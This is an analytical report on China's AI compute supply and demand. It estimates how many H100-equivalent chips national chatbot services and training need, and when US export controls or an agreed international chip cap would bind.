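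China's official token total for June 2026 already averages 125,000 tokens per person per day, and the wider measure that TechNode reports averages 357,000. Much of that appears to be reused text, so the number of chips needed is probably closer to what DeepSeek's rate implies than to what the table's rate implies.

### What a government can do that a company cannot

A government could requisition chips from private companies. Taking the 55,000 H100e that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies use to recommend videos and products would let it serve another 580 million light users. But requisition wouldn't get around a cap on the national stock, because it only moves chips from one user to another. It also couldn't reach the roughly one million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Chinese state may also have enough influence without seizing chips. According to The Decoder, the state-backed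 AI fund is the only outside investor with voting rights in DeepSeek.

A government can also decide who gets chips first. A *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Magzter reports that shortages were so severe that Chinese officials intervened in the distribution of SMIC's output to give Huawei priority. Tom's Hardware reports that officials were also overseeing the allocation of the remaining high-end chips. Some local governments now do something similar with tokens. In December 2026 the state news agency Xinhua described platforms in Guangdong province and the city of Hefei that match tokens to regions and users, as well as vouchers and loans that help small firms pay for tokens.

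Ranking users by priority could save a lot of compute because a few users consume so much of it. A government could guarantee everyone a small daily quota and ration agents among hospitals, factories and the army. Foreign customers would be an obvious group to cut, but losing them would hurt developers. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, found that text services earn Chinese developers little at home and that foreign demand now drives their growth.

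Beijing can order data centres to buy Chinese chips, and already does so for those it supports. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia also pay up to half the electricity costs of large sites with domestic chips. This subsidy is small compared with the price of the hardware. At Inner Mongolia's price of about $0.05 per kilowatt-hour, a chip that draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the data centre's other power use, uses about $610 of electricity a year. The subsidy is therefore at most about $305 a year per chip, while Epoch AI assumes that an Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000.

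The order to buy domestic chips hurts training more than serving. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, Huawei's 950DT offers as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300, but less than a third as much arithmetic. A ministry that mainly wants to generate answers may therefore pay little extra for the Huawei chip, as long as the software uses it well.

Finally, a government can pay for data centres that would lose money. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) describes a draft plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of data centres. State telephone companies would operate most of the network, and at least 80% of its core technology would be Chinese. The Standard's *China prepares US295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reports that discussions were at an early stage and details could change.

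If half of the money were spent on chips at $20,000 each, it would buy 7.4 million Ascend 950DTs, or 3.7 million H100e. Over five years, that is 740,000 H100e a year, most of what Huawei is making in 2026. Until Chinese factories produce more memory, a bigger budget would mostly take chips from other Chinese buyers or push up prices. KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* describes a government-backed expansion of chip factories, but the memory shortage also limits what that expansion can achieve.

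### China's national computing network

China has tried for years to make better use of its data centres by connecting them. Its Eastern Data, Western Computing programme encouraged construction in western provinces, where wind and solar power are cheap. The programme had produced 633 large data centres by 2024, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, but some western sites were only 20% to 30% in use, against a goal of more than 60%. TechRadar cites local reports that up to 80% of new capacity was idle.

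Local officials had competed to attract data centres without making sure there were customers, fast fibre-optic links or enough skilled staff. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* explains that mixed hardware is another obstacle, because Nvidia's and Huawei's chips use different software. A government can fund unprofitable sites for longer than a company can, but this also lets it keep building in the wrong places. Carnegie China's *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026) suggests that Beijing now wants data centres partly to absorb surplus renewable power, a reason to build them even where few people need the compute.

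Distance is less of a problem for a chatbot than for a training run. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) puts the network delay between Inner Mongolia and Beijing at no more than 5 milliseconds. A service that writes 50 tokens a second takes 20 milliseconds per token, so users would not notice the delay. Mixed hardware also matters less, since each site can run its own copy of the model.

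The government can now monitor most of this capacity but can't yet direct it. By March 2026, a national monitoring platform had connected about 72% of China's AI computing capacity, according to CGTN (2026). Gao Wen, who directs the Shenzhen laboratory that runs a test version of the network, says it should begin to share tasks within companies or between cooperating firms over five years. Moving work freely among all providers could take one or two decades, he says in China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026). *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the state planning agency also says market forces will play the decisive role, so the network is some way from a system in which Beijing assigns every chip.

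Pooling can add a lot of capacity when many chips are idle. A site with 10,000 H100e that is busy 25% of the time does the work of 2,500 fully used chips. Raising its use to 60% would add the work of another 3,500 without any purchases. But China may now have less idle capacity to pool. Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026) gives an official usage rate of 71.4% for China's computing facilities in June 2026. If this rate holds for AI chips, perfect pooling could increase their output by at most 40%. It may not hold, because the figure covers computing facilities in general. It is also far above the 20% that ChinaTalk assumed for China's whole fleet of AI chips.

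CGTN states that the official March figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, which also settles the question of number format that ChinaTalk's reader left open. On that basis, the 2,185 exaFLOPS that China reported for June 2026 equal 2.2 million H100e, up from 1.6 million at the end of 2025. The increase of 600,000 in six months is close to half of the 1.1 million H100e that all Chinese designers may make in 2026.

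### Savings open to any operator

Any operator, public or private, can serve more people by using a smaller model for easy questions. Suppose 90% of requests go to a model that needs a tenth of the compute. The average request then takes 19% as much compute as before (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1), so the same chips can handle about five times as many requests. Sparser models give a similar saving.

Lower precision helps too. Moving a model from 8 bits to 4 halves the time needed to read it from memory, and also speeds up the arithmetic on chips with a 4-bit mode. An operator can make this change only once, though, and going much below 4 bits risks making the model's answers worse.

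Huawei has already used cheaper memory in half of its 2026 chips. Epoch AI finds no sign in Huawei's plans through 2029 that it will do so again, but thinks a severe enough shortage could change those plans. New model designs that depend less on fast memory would make chips with cheaper memory more useful.

Huawei also connects more chips into one system, with up to 8,192 in its new Atlas 950 SuperPoD compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. Epoch AI thinks this could suit sparse models, but only if the software keeps most of the traffic local. Graylin is more doubtful and thinks the approach is much better at speeding up training than at making each token cheaper. Huawei has not published the network measurements that would show who is right.

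Keeping chips for longer raises the stock without increasing production. If China adds 1.1 million H100e a year, its stock levels off at 4.4 million when chips last four years and at 8.8 million when they last eight. Companies with limited space and power often replace old chips with faster ones. A state with empty data centres and surplus wind power has less reason to do so, since an H100 costs about $610 a year to run in Inner Mongolia and about $30,000 to replace.

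### Efficiency gains against growing demand

The number of chips a service needs grows with demand and falls with efficiency:

*growth in chips needed = growth in tokens ÷ growth in tokens per chip*

The efficiency figures come from executives, not industry-wide measurements. Tencent's president says that computing efficiency is doubling every year. Fang Lei, who chairs DataCanvas, told Xinhua that if the recent trend continues, a token will cost a thousandth as much in three years. That would be a tenfold fall each year, but prices also depend on competition and hardware costs. Fang's company also sells computing services. A yearly doubling in efficiency is the safer assumption.

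Demand has grown faster. China's official token total grew about threefold a year in the first half of 2026, and ChinaTalk puts global growth at fivefold. Individual services can grow much faster. According to CGTN (2026), ByteDance's Doubao went from 100 billion tokens a day in May 2024 to more than 120 trillion in March 2026. That is almost fiftyfold a year. A new model can also raise demand suddenly. TechNode reports that Tencent's Hunyuan 3 handled 68 times as many tokens in its first week as its predecessor had.

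The table starts with the official 2.2 million H100e in June 2026, with 1.1 million added each year and efficiency doubling every year. Values in the other rows are multiples of their June 2026 level.

| | June 2026 | June 2027 | June 2028 | June 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in China, H100e | 2.2 million | 3.3 million | 4.4 million | 5.5 million |
| Tokens they can process | 1 | 3 | 8 | 20 |
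| Demand, if it triples every year | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Demand, if it grows fivefold every year | 1 | 5 | 25 | 125 |

If demand triples, supply keeps up for about two years. If demand grows fivefold, by June 2028 people want three times as many tokens as the chips can process. The supply row may be too high for 2027, because part of Huawei's 2026 output used stockpiled foreign memory that Chinese factories must now replace.

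Past growth is an imperfect guide to demand. Official totals count the tokens that services processed, so they leave out requests that a quota blocked. Greater efficiency also raises demand, because people use more tokens when tokens become cheaper. A government can reduce demand by charging for heavy use, and Xinhua reports that Chinese services are moving quickly from free trials to metered billing.

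### Serving, training and research

A chip that is serving users cannot also train the next model. The table divides a fixed stock of one million H100e between serving and training, using ChinaTalk's rate for serving and 40% utilisation for training.

| Share of chips serving users | Tokens a day for each person in China | Training compute in 90 days, FLOP | Equivalent number of the largest training runs |
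|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6,800 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 3,800 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 3 |
| 10% | 750 | 2.8 × 10^27 | 5.5 |

The last column overstates how many finished models the state would get, because developers use much of their compute for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. OpenAI shifted compute towards serving users as its audience grew, and reached its roughly even split in 2025.

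China appears to lean further towards serving. ChinaTalk estimates that China uses 431,000 H100e for serving and 128,000 for training. The training estimate starts with DeepSeek-V3's reported chip-hours, increased by half to allow for underreporting, and adds estimates for other laboratories, the military and video models, for a total of 298 million H100e-hours a year. At 40% utilisation, that is 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly less than one of the largest training runs uses. Either the estimate is too low or Chinese developers train far smaller models than leading American developers do.

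A state can avoid most of this trade-off by serving another developer's openly released model. It could then use nearly all its chips for serving, but its service would improve only when other developers released better models. A state that wants to lead in AI can't rely on other developers' models, so a compute limit would constrain it much sooner. Such a state would also depend more on foreign hardware, since Graylin and colleagues report that the most advanced Chinese models are still trained largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips at foreign partners.

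Safety testing also needs compute. Several people at Chinese laboratories told Graylin that developers short of chips are more likely to skimp on it. These people would benefit from looser controls, so their claim is partly lobbying, but testing earns no revenue and would be easy to cut.

### Imposed and agreed limits

China has no duty to respect American export controls, and breaks no promise by building its own factories, allowing trade in smuggled chips or letting its companies rent compute abroad. The United States enforces the limit through the companies and countries that supply China, so the limit lasts only as long as China needs them. Graylin thinks the controls do hamper Chinese developers, but that tightening the controls further would achieve less now that developers have organised their work around the shortage. Critics of the controls add that workarounds become permanent,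 even though a later US government can reverse the controls.

An agreed limit could also cover chips made in China. The state would have a reason to comply if its rival accepted the same limit and inspectors could check both. But a state that runs the service is also the government that inspectors depend on for access, records and police help, and it would lose compute if it reported itself.

China's monitoring platform could give inspectors a live list of about 1.4 million H100e, far better than anything outsiders have now. But the government controls the database, which in March 2026 did not cover 28% of capacity, or about half a million H100e. If the government's opening declaration listed only the chips on the platform, the undeclared chips could perform three of the largest training runs in 90 days.

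Negotiators would also have to agree on how many chips a public service needs. Suppose China asked for enough to give each person 10,000 tokens a day. That would take 1.3 million H100e at ChinaTalk's rate, but only 60,000 at DeepSeek's. If the agreement allowed the higher number and the service were as efficient as DeepSeek's, China could legally hold more than 1.2 million spare H100e, enough for seven or eight of the largest training runs in 90 days. A cap based on the needs of a public service would therefore need either checks on how the chips are used or regular cuts as efficiency improves.

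No such negotiation is under way. Graylin found that Chinese participants at a Shanghai conference in July 2026 were willing to cooperate on AI but doubted that the United States would keep an agreement. Several supported an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the nuclear inspection agency, which would commit states to much less than a limit on chips would.

### When each limit binds, and for how long

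The table compares a basic service, which gives each of 1.4 billion people 1,000 tokens a day, with a heavy one, which gives each person 100,000. The heavy service needs 13.3 million H100e at ChinaTalk's rate and 600,000 at DeepSeek's.

| Limit | Basic service | Heavy service |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100e per unmonitored cluster (agreed) | Binds only if the state hides the service | Binds only if the state hides the service |
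| 12 million TPP of rented chips (imposed) | Does not bind | Removes up to a million H100e, about a year of Chinese production |
| US controls on chips, memory and machines (imposed) | Do not bind | Bind at ChinaTalk's rate, not yet at DeepSeek's |
| Cap of 2 million H100e on the national stock (agreed) | Does not bind | Binds at ChinaTalk's rate, not yet at DeepSeek's |

The limit on small clusters does not affect a declared service on monitored chips, and it might not stop a hidden one either. At DeepSeek's rate, about 370 clusters of 16 H100s could give the whole population a basic chatbot, and each cluster has enough memory for a copy of DeepSeek-V3. The state would actually need more clusters, because small ones are less efficient than DeepSeek's large, pooled service.

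How long the US controls bind a heavy service depends on how fast use grows. At ChinaTalk's rate, China would need six times the compute it had in June 2026. With 1.1 million new H100e a year and efficiency doubling, it would have enough before June 2028 if use per person stayed at 100,000 tokens. If use tripled every year, the shortage would last until Chinese production grew much faster, which could happen around 2030 in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario. At DeepSeek's rate, the controls don't bind yet, but they would begin to bind between mid-2028 and mid-2029 if use grew fivefold every year.

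Under an agreed cap of 2 million H100e, a service could grow only by becoming more efficient. At ChinaTalk's rate, the cap would bind a heavy service for a little under three years if use per person stayed the same. At DeepSeek's rate, the cap would start to bind after about three years if use tripled annually, and after little more than one year if use grew fivefold. These estimates assume that every chip serves users, so a state that also trains its own models would reach the limit earlier.
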